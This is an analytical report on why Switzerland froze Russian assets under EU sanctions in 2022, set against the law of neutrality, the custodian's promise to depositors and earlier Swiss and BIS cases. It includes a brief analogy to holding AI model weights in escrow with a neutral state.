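# Switzerland's adoption of EU sanctions on Russia in 2022 and the limits of neutral custody

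## What neutrality requires of a state, and what a custodian promises

Switzerland is a permanently neutral state and a large holder of foreign wealth, some of it Russian. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia, under which it froze the assets that sanctioned Russians kept in the country. *Questions over Swiss neutrality* (Peter, 2022) recounts that until then the government had only tried to stop Russia from using Switzerland to evade others' sanctions.

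Switzerland's Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) soon had to explain whether the country was still neutral. In *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* (2022), it answered "No, absolutely not" to the suggestion that the government had abandoned neutrality. Whether that is right depends on what neutrality obliges a state to do. The written rules on this are old and few, and they mostly concern soldiers and ships.

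### The law of neutrality

The law of neutrality is the part of international law that sets the rights and duties of states that stay out of a war between other states. Governments codified it at The Hague in 1907 in Convention V, for war on land, and Convention XIII, for war at sea. Switzerland ratified both in 1910, and nobody has updated them since. The rules apply only to wars between states, not to civil wars, and they do not apply where the UN Security Council has authorised the use of force. Russia vetoed any such decision in February 2022, so the law of neutrality applied fully to the war in Ukraine.

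Much of the law concerns territory. Under the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), belligerents (the states at war) may not move troops or convoys of munitions across neutral ground, recruit there, or build radio stations there to communicate with their forces, and the neutral state must not let them. The Swiss Federal Council's *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022), a report to parliament, extends the ban to belligerents' use of installations on neutral territory for cyber operations, if the operations amount to direct military action and a state is behind them.

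The treaties bar a neutral state from supplying arms to belligerents but allow its private companies to sell them to either side. The explicit ban on state supply is in Article 6 of the naval treaty, the *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907), and covers warships, ammunition and "war material of any kind whatever". Switzerland takes it to apply to land war as well. A neutral government need not stop private sales, but if it restricts them, Article 9 of Convention V obliges it to apply the restriction impartially to both belligerents.

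This equal treatment can hurt the victim of an attack. When Germany and Denmark asked in 2022 for permission to pass Swiss-made war materiel on to Ukraine, Switzerland refused, citing its export statute and the law of neutrality. It also turned down requests for helmets and bulletproof vests for the Ukrainian forces. Because it had adopted EU sanctions that cut off exports of certain military goods to Russia, it had to restrict the same exports to Ukraine.

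A permanently neutral state must also avoid peacetime commitments that would make it break the rules of neutrality once a war begins. Lawyers call this duty one of the anticipatory effects of neutrality. Switzerland therefore writes suspension clauses into its military cooperation agreements, so that it can drop an obligation unilaterally if neutrality requires it. A neutral state may want a similar clause in any binding long-term commitment about something of military use.

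### Sanctions and foreign property in the 1907 texts

Neither convention mentions economic sanctions. The closest provision is the duty of equal treatment in Article 9. Its scope depends on Article 7, which covers the export and transport of arms, munitions and "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet". A lawyer for a Russian depositor could try to argue that this phrase includes money, since money buys weapons, but the rest of the treaty offers little support. Article 7 deals with the movement of goods, and Article 18, the only provision on finance, establishes only that a private person from a neutral country does not take a belligerent's side by lending to it. It does not entitle the belligerent to the loan or allow the lender to make it against the wishes of his own government.

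The Swiss Federal Council reads the texts in the same way. It confines the duty of equal treatment to "militarily relevant" goods and services, meaning those that directly support a belligerent's ability to fight, and holds that the law of neutrality neither required nor prohibited the economic sanctions on Russia. It lists the freezing of accounts among the matters that the law does not govern. What counts as militarily relevant can depend on the war, however. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, the government counted oil as militarily relevant because Yugoslavia had no reserves and could not keep fighting without imports. Switzerland stayed out of the EU's oil embargo because equal treatment would have required it to cut off NATO members too.

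The Federal Council's earlier *White Paper on Neutrality* (1993) states the same position more broadly. It holds that a permanently neutral state has no duty to extend its neutrality to economic matters, and that the law of 1907 covers almost nothing about economic warfare. Both documents come from a government with an obvious interest in its own freedom of action, and there is very little case law to check them against. However, the wording of the treaties supports the government on this point.

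The treaties contain no general rule protecting property that a belligerent or its citizens have left in a neutral country. Convention V's only article on such property concerns railways. In case of necessity, a neutral state may keep and use rolling stock that comes from a belligerent's territory, to the same extent as the belligerent has used the neutral's, and compensation is due for the use. The naval treaty lets a neutral state disable a warship that stays in port longer than permitted and hold it for the rest of the war. It also allows something close to custody. A belligerent that has captured a merchant ship may, if the neutral state agrees, leave the ship in a neutral port until a prize court (a court that rules on whether a capture was lawful) has decided who gets it.

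The neutrality treaties contain no general duty to return property on request, only narrow duties such as freeing a ship that a belligerent has seized in neutral waters. Their drafters were not thinking of bank accounts, and the provisions on railway rolling stock are a weak basis for a broader rule. The preamble to the naval treaty comes closest to a promise of constancy, since it says that neutral states should not change their rules during a war. But it concerns ships and ports, and it allows changes that experience shows are necessary to protect the neutral state's own rights. Any firmer protection for foreign property has to come from other law, above all the law of the host state.

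### Neutrality policy

A neutral state uses neutrality policy to settle what the law leaves open. The FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026) defines this policy as everything a neutral state does on its own initiative to make its permanent neutrality predictable and credible. Neutrality protects a small country only if the great powers believe in it before a war starts, and a state that did only the legal minimum might not convince them. So a neutral state also has to decide, with no treaty to guide it, whether to expel diplomats, receive a belligerent's ministers, impose travel bans or freeze accounts.

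The government followed this division in February 2022. It first checked the EU's sanctions packages against the law of neutrality and found no conflict. It then considered whether adopting them would damage Switzerland's credibility as a neutral and, using Russia's gross breach of international law as the criterion, concluded that they would not. The FDFA added that Switzerland would not adopt future EU sanctions automatically, because the government would weigh its interests in each case.

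Neutrality policy is meant to make the state predictable, but the state sets it case by case, in response to circumstances that nobody can know in advance. A general in a neighbouring country can predict that Switzerland will not let his tanks through, but a foreign depositor has no comparable rule for predicting whether his account will stay open.

Swiss practice has moved between two versions of neutrality, which have different consequences for a depositor. Integral neutrality rules out both military involvement and economic sanctions, while differential neutrality rules out only military involvement. Both are compatible with permanent neutrality, under which the state stays out of all wars rather than deciding case by case.

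Switzerland joined the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN, in 1920 on terms that excused it from the League's military measures but not its economic sanctions. This became known as differential neutrality. In 1938, as the League lost its authority, Switzerland obtained the League Council's consent to stay out of sanctions altogether, and it kept to this integral neutrality through the Second World War and into the Cold War. Its present practice is again differential in substance. Volt Switzerland's *Neutrality initiative*, a factsheet from a political party that argues against stricter rules, grants that integral neutrality is better for predictability and equal treatment but objects that it leaves the government no room to react. The neutrality initiative, which Swiss voters rejected in September 2026, would have written a version of integral neutrality into the constitution, with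 an exception for UN sanctions.

Integral neutrality is the better version for a depositor, but it is less secure than it looks because Switzerland decides which version to follow. Switzerland also decides whether to be neutral at all. The Federal Council held in 1993 that the country had never accepted an international obligation to remain neutral forever and could give up the status unilaterally. The Hague conventions also allow a party to withdraw on a year's notice.

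### What the Swiss constitution leaves open

The Swiss constitution does not specify what neutrality requires. It mentions neutrality twice, both times in lists of official duties. Article 173 of the *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (1999) requires the Federal Assembly, the Swiss parliament, to take measures to safeguard the country's external security, independence and neutrality. Article 185 gives the Federal Council the same task and lets it issue temporary ordinances to counter serious threats to public order or security.

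Neither article defines neutrality or mentions sanctions. Article 2 of the *Federal Constitution*, on the country's aims, does not mention neutrality. Nor does Article 54, which commits Swiss foreign policy to goals including independence, welfare, human rights and peaceful coexistence.

In 1847 the Diet, the assembly that prepared the first federal constitution, deliberately left neutrality out of the country's stated purposes. It regarded neutrality as a means to an end, and thought the country might one day have to abandon it for the sake of independence. Later governments have kept to that view. The government and parliament of the day therefore decide what neutrality entails, within the limits of international law and ordinary statutes. One such statute, the Embargo Act, provides that the government may enforce sanctions adopted by the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation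 in Europe or Switzerland's main trading partners.

### The custodian's promise

Neutrality is a relation between states at war and states at peace. Custody is a private arrangement in origin, and it involves three parties. The depositor owns something and wants it held. The custodian, such as a bank, holds it. The host state's law applies where the property is held, and that state can override the custodian's promises even if it never promised the depositor anything itself.

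What the custodian undertakes comes down to three things:

1. Safekeeping: it will keep the asset intact.
2. Refusal: it will not let anyone else have it.
3. Return: it will give the asset back, or release it to someone the depositor has named, on the terms they agreed.

A freeze is a ban on using or moving the assets of a listed person or company. The listed person still owns the securities but cannot sell or withdraw them. The bank still keeps them safe and out of strangers' hands, but it breaks its promise to return them. This is not a breach of contract if the contract allows the bank to obey local law, as a prudent bank would insist.

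Immobilisation has the same effect on a different kind of depositor. In the Russian case, it means the ban on transactions with the Russian central bank's reserves. The central bank still owns the money but cannot access it. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which administers Swiss sanctions, counts these reserves separately from frozen assets.

Confiscation permanently takes an asset from its owner and breaks all three promises. The custodian no longer keeps the asset for the depositor, someone else has it, and nothing is left to return. Confiscation differs greatly from a freeze in law, but a depositor can find the difference hard to judge, because he does not know whether his frozen assets will be released or confiscated, and the decision lies with governments he cannot influence.

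Neutrality can also conflict more directly with the promise of return. If a neutral state is the custodian of an asset with military uses and the depositor goes to war, handing it back may look like the supply of war material that Article 6 of the naval convention forbids. The article does not specify whether returning a belligerent's own property counts as supply, so a cautious government would want the right to refuse, much as Switzerland keeps the right to suspend its military agreements.

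The same three promises would apply to holding AI model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A state that relies on a model might want a copy held abroad, beyond the reach of a rival or of the company that made it. The usual arrangement is escrow, in which a third party holds something and hands it over when agreed conditions are met, and a neutral country is an obvious candidate for that role. Unlike gold or bonds, weights can be stolen by copying them, so a promise to refuse others access is harder to keep and a breach is harder to notice. Return matters as much as it does for money, because the depositor needs the weights released when the conditions are met. It is unclear whether any neutral state could credibly promise to hold weights for a state that may later fall out with the host's neighbours.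 Switzerland faced that situation with Russian money in 2022.

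## Swiss sanctions and foreign assets in Switzerland before 2022

Shields and Koltrowitz (2022), in the Reuters report *Switzerland joins EU sanctions against Russia despite neutral status since 1815*, called the decision of 28 February 2022 a "sharp deviation from the country's traditional neutrality". Whether they were right matters to anyone who keeps property in a neutral country. Russian depositors were unlucky if Switzerland had stayed out of sanctions for the previous two centuries, but they misjudged a risk they could have looked up if it had been joining sanctions on and off since the 1930s.

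The answer depends partly on which sanctions Switzerland joined before 2022 and on what happened to foreign property held in Switzerland when a stronger state wanted it.

### Sanctions from the League of Nations to Rhodesia

Switzerland first took part in international sanctions in 1935, after Italy invaded Ethiopia. It was not exempt from the economic measures the League of Nations called for, but it adopted only some of them. It restricted credit to Italy but kept buying Italian goods. It also banned arms exports to Italy and, under the duty of equal treatment, to Ethiopia, which hurt Ethiopia more because Italy made its own weapons.

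After returning to integral neutrality in 1938, Switzerland stayed out of sanctions and later out of the UN. In 1954 its foreign ministry drew up guidelines that defined a neutral state's duties very strictly. In practice, Switzerland was less strict. The Swiss Federal Council acknowledges that in 1951 the country secretly agreed, mainly under American pressure, to take part in the CoCom embargo, by which Western states kept strategic goods from the Communist bloc.

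In 1966 the UN Security Council ordered an economic embargo on Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. Switzerland was not a UN member and held that a neutral state could not submit to mandatory sanctions, but it did not want to help others evade them. It therefore limited its trade with Rhodesia to the average level of a period before the sanctions, a rule called *courant normal* (normal flow of trade). Swiss firms could keep trading but could not take over business that others had given up. The government took a similar approach to Russia in 2014.

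### Iraq and the white paper of 1993

By 1981 the government had come to believe that joining UN economic sanctions raised no particular problem under the law of neutrality, though joining military ones would. It acted on this view in 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait and the Security Council imposed sweeping sanctions. Switzerland had no obligation to take part, because its voters had rejected UN membership in 1986, but it adopted the non-military measures anyway. It had never done this before with UN sanctions. It did not join the military action, and when the allied air campaign began in January 1991, it closed its airspace to the coalition's combat aircraft and troop transports. It adopted measures against Libya and against Serbia and Montenegro in 1992.

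The government later explained its reasons in the white paper of November 1993, which the FDFA published. The 1907 rules date from a time when war was a legitimate way to settle a dispute and a third state could be indifferent to it, but the UN Charter bans the use of force. The white paper argues that when the Security Council acts against a state that has broken the peace, it is enforcing the law for all members, not waging war, so a neutral state has no middle position to take. A neutral state that kept trading would help the lawbreaker and profit from other countries' restraint.

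The white paper extends the argument to sanctions that a group of states, such as the EU, imposes without the UN. It says that such sanctions can also restore order, and that other countries will not respect neutrality if it means doing business with a sanctioned lawbreaker. The government was therefore willing in principle to join them. It would decide case by case, based on Switzerland's interests and whether joining or staying out would do more to restore respect for international law.

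The argument is weaker for sanctions adopted by a group of neighbouring states, because only the Security Council can decide with binding effect who has broken the peace. The Swiss Federal Council relies on this difference to explain why the law of neutrality still applies to a war on which the Security Council is deadlocked, since nobody has ruled authoritatively on who the aggressor is. A sanctioned state can fairly reply that Switzerland accepts its neighbours' view on this question when it freezes accounts, but treats the question as open when it refuses to supply arms. The Swiss position is legally consistent, but it lets governments that may be parties to the dispute decide what happens to a depositor's assets.

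The white paper's chapter on the EU contains a more practical argument. Once Austria joined the Union, as it did in 1995, EU members would surround Switzerland and could stop its trade with a sanctioned country from crossing their territory. From then on, according to the white paper, Switzerland would be "unable to ignore economic sanctions imposed by the Union". The passage is about goods in transit, but Swiss banks also depend on access to foreign markets. The white paper was available to Russian investors more than 28 years before the freeze.

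The new policy had opponents from the start. The white paper was an annex to the government's foreign policy report, and Swiss Parliament's *Aussenpolitik der Schweiz in den neunziger Jahren* (1994) records that five members of the committee examining the report wanted to send it back for revision. The majority recommended taking note of it.

In November 1991, Switzerland imposed its own sanctions, similar to the EU's, on some of the Yugoslav republics. It first adopted EU sanctions in 1998–99, against Yugoslavia over the conflict in Kosovo. The government justified this by citing serious violations of international law that affected Switzerland in particular, because it had a large Kosovan community and expected refugees. It left out the oil embargo because of the duty of equal treatment, but introduced compulsory notification so that nobody could use Swiss territory to evade the EU's measures.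 It also banned military overflights by NATO aircraft and suspended export licences for war materiel to NATO members.

In the FDFA's *Swiss Neutrality in Practice* (2000), a government working group concluded that the decisions on sanctions and transit flights had not looked coherent, and that the Swiss understanding of neutrality was not well enough known. Seven years earlier, a white paper had promised constancy and predictability.

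### The Embargo Act

Until 2003 Switzerland had no general statute on sanctions. The government issued each set of measures as an ordinance based directly on its constitutional power to safeguard the country's interests, now in Article 184. Lexology's *Sanctions 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes these as autonomous, unilateral measures. In March 2002 Swiss voters approved UN membership, which made Security Council sanctions binding on the country. In the same month parliament passed the Embargo Act, which took effect on 1 January 2003.

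Article 1 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Implementation of International Sanctions* (2002) allows Switzerland to "enact compulsory measures in order to implement sanctions" on two conditions. The sanctions must come from the UN, the OSCE or Switzerland's most significant trading partners, which in practice means the EU. They must also serve to secure compliance with international law, particularly respect for human rights. Sanctions that a trading partner imposed in a purely commercial dispute would presumably fail the second condition.

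The Federal Council can adopt sanctions in full, in part or not at all, unless the Security Council has made them binding. According to the FDFA's *Neutralité et sanctions*, it weighs the legal position against Switzerland's interests in foreign policy and foreign trade each time. SECO's *Legal basis* explains that the Act contains only general rules on matters such as disclosure, supervision, appeals and penalties, while a separate ordinance sets out the measures against each country or regime.

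The Act lets the government implement only sanctions ordered by the UN, the OSCE or a major trading partner. The government can do less than the EU has done, but it cannot use the Act to freeze the account of a person whom none of them has sanctioned. This fits the 1993 white paper, which held that economic sanctions have most effect if a sizeable group of states imposes them. To act alone, the government has to go back to Article 184 of the constitution, which the Act expressly leaves available. SECO implements sanctions and the FDFA is responsible for national freezes, according to *International sanctions and independent freezing measures* by FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor.

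Good relations with the Swiss government are therefore not enough to protect a depositor's account. Whether Switzerland may freeze it under the Act depends mostly on decisions by the UN and the EU, where the depositor may have no allies.

### Iran, Syria and Crimea

The government used its discretion freely over the next decade. In 2011 it adopted only some of the EU's new sanctions on Iran, leaving out the oil embargo and the measures against the Central Bank of Iran. War looked possible, and would have triggered Switzerland's duties as a neutral state. Switzerland also represented American interests in Iran, and the government judged this channel more useful than full adoption. In the same year it adopted all the EU's sanctions against Syria because of the Assad government's human rights violations. The conflict there was internal, so the law of neutrality did not apply.

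Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 was a harder case because Russian forces had intervened in another state and the Swiss government held that neutrality applied. According to the Swiss Federal Council, Switzerland adopted every EU measure directly related to the annexation, including a ban on trade in certain goods with Crimea, but declined the additional sanctions against Russia itself. Volt Switzerland writes, less precisely, that Switzerland declined the EU's Crimea sanctions.

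Instead of adopting the EU's additional sanctions, the Swiss government introduced rules to stop people from using Switzerland to get around them. It required certain Russian banks and companies to get authorisation before issuing long-term financial instruments in Switzerland, and it tightened export controls. Banks could not start new business with people on the EU's list, but those people's existing accounts stayed open. Because of its duty of equal treatment, the government extended its ban on firearm imports from Russia to cover imports from Ukraine. It also closed Swiss airspace to both sides, which the EU did not do.

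Switzerland's official reason for not imposing sanctions on Russia in 2014 was mediation. It chaired the OSCE that year and thought it could achieve more if both sides trusted it. Economic interests also mattered. While the EU and the United States were still planning their sanctions, President Didier Burkhalter called for a balance between international law and Swiss interests. Agence Europe's *Switzerland decides no sanctions on Russia yet* quotes him as saying that Russia's economic and financial interests in Switzerland "are very big".

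Switzerland left Russian clients' existing accounts alone after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, which could have reassured those clients. But the government had promised nothing for the future, and its reasons depended on the circumstances of 2014. In 2022 it explained that Russia had at first been willing to negotiate over eastern Ukraine, that Switzerland had held the OSCE chair, and that the scale of the war was now different.

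### German property after 1945

Switzerland had frozen the property of a country at war long before it had a sanctions policy. During the Second World War it held German assets, and its central bank, the Swiss National Bank, bought gold from Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank. The *Interim Report on Gold* (1998) by the Bergier Commission, a panel of historians that Switzerland set up in 1996, puts these purchases at about 1.2 billion Swiss francs. The Reichsbank had stolen part of this gold from the central banks of occupied countries and melted it down to conceal its origin.

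The Allies could put strong pressure on Switzerland because it kept reserves in New York. In April 1940 the United States froze Norwegian and Danish assets after Germany invaded both countries. According to *Tables and Charts*, a US State Department list of wartime agreements, the freeze eventually covered every European country except the United Kingdom. Switzerland therefore lost access to its New York reserves, although it was neutral.

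An Allied delegation came to Bern in February 1945, and on 16 February the Federal Council froze German assets in Switzerland. Under the Washington Agreement of May 1946, Switzerland paid the Allies 250 million francs in gold, and they dropped their claims over the gold it had bought from the Reichsbank. Switzerland also promised to liquidate property in the country owned by Germans living in Germany and to give the Allies half the proceeds. The United States agreed to release the Swiss assets it had frozen.

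The liquidation would have been a confiscation for the owners, even though the agreement provided for compensation in German currency. Switzerland was slow to carry it out. In 1952 a new settlement replaced it with a single payment of 121.5 million francs to the Allies, which West Germany financed. After seven years, the German owners could recover most of their property because West Germany had become a partner of the Allies.

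The legal argument over the gold centred on another custodian, the Banque de France. Belgium had entrusted gold to the bank, which gave it to the Germans. Georges Sauser-Hall, a law professor who advised the Swiss National Bank in 1946, put the main blame on the French bank. Legal Anthology's *Consultation pour la Banque Nationale Suisse Concernant Les Operations D'Or Avec La Reichsbank* recounts that he called the handover a very grave error because the gold was not even on occupied territory. Although the gold was out of their reach, the Germans could still put pressure on the bank that held it.

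### Czechoslovak and Baltic gold at the Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel is a bank for central banks, founded in 1930 to handle German reparations. Although it is in Switzerland, it is an international institution with special immunities, so the Swiss government did not make its decisions about gold. BIS's *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930–1945* (1997) stresses that the bank had no vaults in Basel. It held its clients' gold in accounts at other central banks, including the Bank of England.

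In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. A hostile press article, *The Bank for International Settlements actually financed Hitler's war machine* (2013), recounts that soldiers went to the Czechoslovak central bank and forced its directors, under threat of death, to send two transfer orders. The first was for the BIS to move 23.1 tonnes of gold from the Czechoslovak BIS account in London to a Reichsbank BIS account in the same building. The second was for the Bank of England to transfer almost 27 tonnes that the Czechoslovak bank held there directly.

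The BIS carried out the first order. Jones (2013), reporting on the Bank of England's own history of the period, values the gold at £5.6 million and adds that the Bank of England later sold gold for the Reichsbank, after the British government had frozen all Czech assets. The gold that the Czechoslovak central bank held in its own name stayed in London.

The BIS calls this the most controversial of its decisions in the period and writes that the order came from the Czechoslovak bank under duress, "as it later transpired". That wording is generous, because the order arrived days after the occupation and favoured the occupier's central bank, so the BIS had every reason to suspect duress at the time. However, the order was valid and came from the people entitled to give it, and on paper the BIS kept the custodian's promise to release the asset on the depositor's instructions. Refusing the order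 would have protected the depositor better. The British freeze kept the rest of the gold away from Germany, which shows that a freeze can serve an owner who is no longer free to speak for himself.

A year later the BIS faced a similar demand. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in the summer of 1940 and claimed the gold that their central banks had deposited with the BIS, but the BIS did not release it. The bank also blocked the dividends due to the three central banks as shareholders. An archive list published by the BIS includes a file covering 1940 to 1967 on the Baltic gold deposits and claims. The BIS returned the gold to the three central banks in 1992, after their countries had regained independence.

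In December 1939, between the two decisions, the bank adopted a code of neutral conduct, but the code does not explain why they differed. It prohibited dealings that would help one belligerent at another's expense, so the BIS could no longer hold German gold in its own name in London. It contained no rule about orders that an occupier had forced a depositor to give, and the Baltic states were not belligerents.

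The BIS's own interests may explain more. In September 1939 over half its assets were invested in Germany, and the Reichsbank had a seat on its board. The Soviet Union had no comparable leverage over the bank. But the bank did not simply defer to Germany. According to the BIS, it blocked the dividends of Norway, Greece and Yugoslavia, all under Axis occupation, but paid those of the Netherlands and of Bohemia and Moravia through the Reichsbank. These decisions followed no obvious rule that a depositor could have relied on.

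Britain also held Baltic gold and refused to give it to Moscow. British Official Wireless' *The Baltic Gold* reported that in August 1940 the government was considering Soviet objections to its ban on transfers. The ban held for almost three decades. In January 1968, according to a parliamentary answer by the prime minister (Hansard, 1988), Britain took the gold's value into account in a claims agreement with the Soviet Union. Britain then sold the gold and used the proceeds to compensate British subjects whose property in the Baltic states had been seized. It gave the three states an equivalent amount of gold only in 1992, after they had regained independence.

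The BIS had an advantage as a custodian because it had no citizens with claims against the Soviet Union to satisfy, but it still depended on the states where it held its assets. *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, a US government report, recounts that the United States had refused before the war to guarantee that the bank could move its funds freely. In July 1942 the United States blocked a transfer of $1 million from the BIS account in New York to the Swiss National Bank, and the BIS's immunities and code of conduct could not get the transfer through.

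### What was new in 2022

Neutral Switzerland had imposed economic sanctions before 2022. It applied some in 1935, joined sanctions in 1998 that the UN had not ordered, and adopted the EU's measures against Syria in full in 2011. The legal reasoning for its sanctions dated from 1993 and the statute from 2002. Switzerland had also frozen German assets in 1945, while Germany was still at war, as Germany's enemies wanted.

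In 2022 Switzerland for the first time adopted whole packages of EU sanctions, without a UN mandate, against a state at war with another state. It had left out important parts of the EU's sanctions in the two closest precedents, Yugoslavia in 1999 and Russia in 2014. In 2022 it also froze the existing accounts of listed Russians, which it had not done after the annexation of Crimea, and barred transactions involving the Russian central bank's reserves, although it had declined to act against Iran's central bank in 2011. Shields and Koltrowitz were right that Switzerland had departed from its recent treatment of Russia, but its tradition of neutrality had never protected depositors from sanctions.

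## The decision of February 2022

On 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion, the Swiss government condemned Russia's recognition of two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine as a violation of international law. In *Eastern Ukraine* (2022), the Swiss Federal Council promised only to examine the EU's new sanctions so that nobody could use Switzerland to get around them. It had taken the same approach after Russia annexed Crimea. On 28 February, the government froze Russian accounts, although neither the Embargo Act nor any treaty had changed in the meantime.

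### The first position, 24–27 February

Ignazio Cassis, Switzerland's president and foreign minister, met the press in Bern on 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. "Neutrality does not mean indifference," he said (Revill and Koltrowitz, Reuters). He announced that Switzerland would in principle adopt the EU's list of sanctioned people, but only to prevent circumvention. When journalists asked whether Switzerland was adopting the EU's sanctions, he could not confirm it, according to *Réaction de la Suisse aux agressions russes en Ukraine (dès 2014)*, a University of Bern chronicle (Ammann, Flückiger and Gerber, 2024).

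The Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research (EAER) put this position into force at 6 p.m. on Friday. EAER's *Situation in Ukraine* (2022) explains that the department added 363 people and four companies to an annex of the 2014 ordinance. Banks could no longer start new business with them and had to report existing business to SECO immediately. The accounts stayed open, but EAER said it was preparing to tighten the measures.

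Guy Parmelin, the head of EAER, defended this position on principle. He told reporters that if Switzerland automatically adopted the sanctions of the EU or others, it "could no longer credibly play the traditional role for which it is valued worldwide", meaning its role as a go-between. AP, which quoted him, thought Switzerland unlikely to go as far as sanctioning Vladimir Putin and his foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, who was due in Geneva the following Tuesday. On Sunday, however, Cassis called it "very probable" that Switzerland would follow the EU, according to Reuters' *Neutral Swiss adopt EU sanctions against Russia in break with past* (2022).

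### The freeze and the new ordinance

The Federal Council adopted the EU sanctions packages of 23 and 25 February at an extraordinary meeting on 28 February. It immediately froze the assets of everyone on the EU's list and applied the EU's financial sanctions to Putin, Lavrov and the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia*, 2022). It also closed Swiss airspace to Russian aircraft and suspended part of a 2009 agreement that made it easier for Russians to get visas.

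The justice minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, announced entry bans on five oligarchs thought to belong to Putin's circle, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland backs full EU sanctions against Russia* (2022). The government could impose such bans under the constitution, so it did not need an EU decision to copy.

On 4 March the Federal Council replaced the 2014 ordinance with the Ukraine Ordinance, which implemented the two EU packages in full. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022) adds that the government banned transactions with the Russian central bank, adopted the EU's 1 March measures on the payment messaging system SWIFT, and froze the assets of people the EU had listed on 28 February.

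The Swiss Federal Council based its new ordinance, the *Verordnung über Massnahmen im Zusammenhang mit der Situation in der Ukraine* (2022), on both the Embargo Act and Article 184 of the constitution, as the preamble shows. It probably needed Article 184 as well because equal treatment required it to restrict some exports to Ukraine too, and the EU had not sanctioned Ukraine. Ammann and colleagues give this reason for why the government relied on Article 184 in the 2014 ordinance.

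### The government's reasons

The government said the deciding factor in its change of policy was Russia's "unprecedented military attack on a sovereign European country". It also cited peace, security and respect for international law as values that Switzerland shares with its neighbours. Cassis told the press that "playing into the hands of an aggressor is not neutral" and, according to Shields and Koltrowitz, called the situation extraordinary. On 4 March the government repeated that the sanctions were "compatible with Switzerland's neutrality".

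The gravity of the attack is a good reason for treating 2022 differently from 2014. But Russia had already invaded when Cassis announced the government's first position on Thursday, so the gravity of the attack does not explain why the government changed its mind by Monday.

Ministers said they had delayed because they needed time. Cassis said on 28 February that the government had first had to examine the possible repercussions for Switzerland. In early March he told the newspaper *SonntagsBlick* that the Federal Council had rarely decided anything so important so quickly, and that it had needed to find a way to go as far as possible with the EU without violating neutrality. The timing partly supports this explanation, since the EAER had announced on Friday that more measures were coming, and the EU adopted the second of the two packages only that day.

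But on Friday Parmelin had argued that automatic adoption would damage Switzerland's standing as a mediator. He had not asked for more time. The government never formally abandoned his argument. It adopted the EU's packages after examining them and promised to decide on later ones case by case, though this would have made little difference to a Russian client whose account it had just frozen.

Ammann and colleagues collect less flattering explanations from press reports of the period. *SonntagsBlick* and the online magazine *Republik* reported that Parmelin had mistakenly failed to submit a formal proposal on sanctions, so his colleagues had nothing to approve on 24 February. In April the newspaper *Le Temps* quoted a confidential letter in which a parliamentary oversight delegation criticised the government for being badly prepared for the invasion. Senior security officials had apparently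 briefed the responsible ministers too late and in too little detail. If these reports are right, the government's first position resulted partly from disorganisation and was not a settled policy of protecting existing accounts.

### Pressure from abroad, from parliament and from the streets

The public foreign pressure on Switzerland is well documented. A German government spokesman said on Friday that every country decided for itself, but that he would be happy if Switzerland supported the EU's sanctions. The EU's ambassador in Bern urged the Swiss to show courage and determination. Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, sought to speak directly with Livia Leu, the top official in the Swiss foreign ministry. These were requests, and neither AP nor the Bern chronicle mentions a threat.

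The government was under at least as much pressure at home. Bern had its largest peace demonstration since the Iraq war in 2003, and many of the protesters criticised the Federal Council. The president of the Centre party complained that the first measures did not go far enough, and the president of the Liberals called for full adoption. The foreign affairs committee of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, summoned Cassis to an extraordinary meeting to justify himself. Of the main parties, only the right-wing Swiss People's Party opposed sanctions. In a Gallup International poll published a month later, 50 per cent of respondents considered the sanctions appropriate and another 34 per cent wanted harsher ones.

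The main business federation, economiesuisse, also backed the government on the day of the decision and expected little direct effect on Swiss foreign trade (*Wirtschaft unterstützt Sanktionen des Bundesrats gegen Russland*, 2022). The finance minister, Ueli Maurer, called the links between the Swiss and Russian financial centres "very small". But AP quoted a report from the Swiss embassy in Moscow that described Switzerland as by far the most important place in the world for rich Russians to manage their wealth.

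Russians had nearly $11 billion in Swiss financial institutions in late 2021, about 30 per cent of their deposits abroad, according to Bank for International Settlements figures cited by AP. Banks later reported several times as much to SECO, but even that was a small part of the Swiss financial centre's business. Depositors who rely heavily on a host country may therefore matter little to it, which gives them little influence when it has to choose.

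Swiss banks' dependence on dollar and euro markets is another plausible motive, but this is an inference. The government did not mention it when announcing the decision, and finews.asia's *Switzerland Adopts EU Sanctions* reports only that the government saw no threat to the financial centre. But a bank that kept serving people under EU and US sanctions would have risked its access to those markets, so the larger banks would probably have become very cautious with such clients even if the Federal Council had kept to its first position.

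Reuters wrote at the time that Switzerland faced growing pressure to side with the West. The timing supports the view that this pressure hastened the decision, though no minister said so publicly. It is hard to say how much each source contributed, because they all came within the same few days and pushed in the same direction.

### Warning, hearing and legal obstacles

For most people on the first list, 72 hours, including one working day, passed between the Swiss ban on new business at 6 p.m. on Friday and the freeze at 6 p.m. on Monday. During that time, Swiss rules still allowed existing clients to move their money, but banks already had to report them to SECO. Cassis's remark on Sunday was a clear signal to clients who had waited for one. People the EU listed on 28 February had four days before the Swiss freeze, and by then they could guess it was coming.

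Attentive depositors could have learned from the 1993 white paper and the Embargo Act, long before 2022, that a freeze was possible, but on 25 February the government was still following the precedent it had set over Crimea in 2014.

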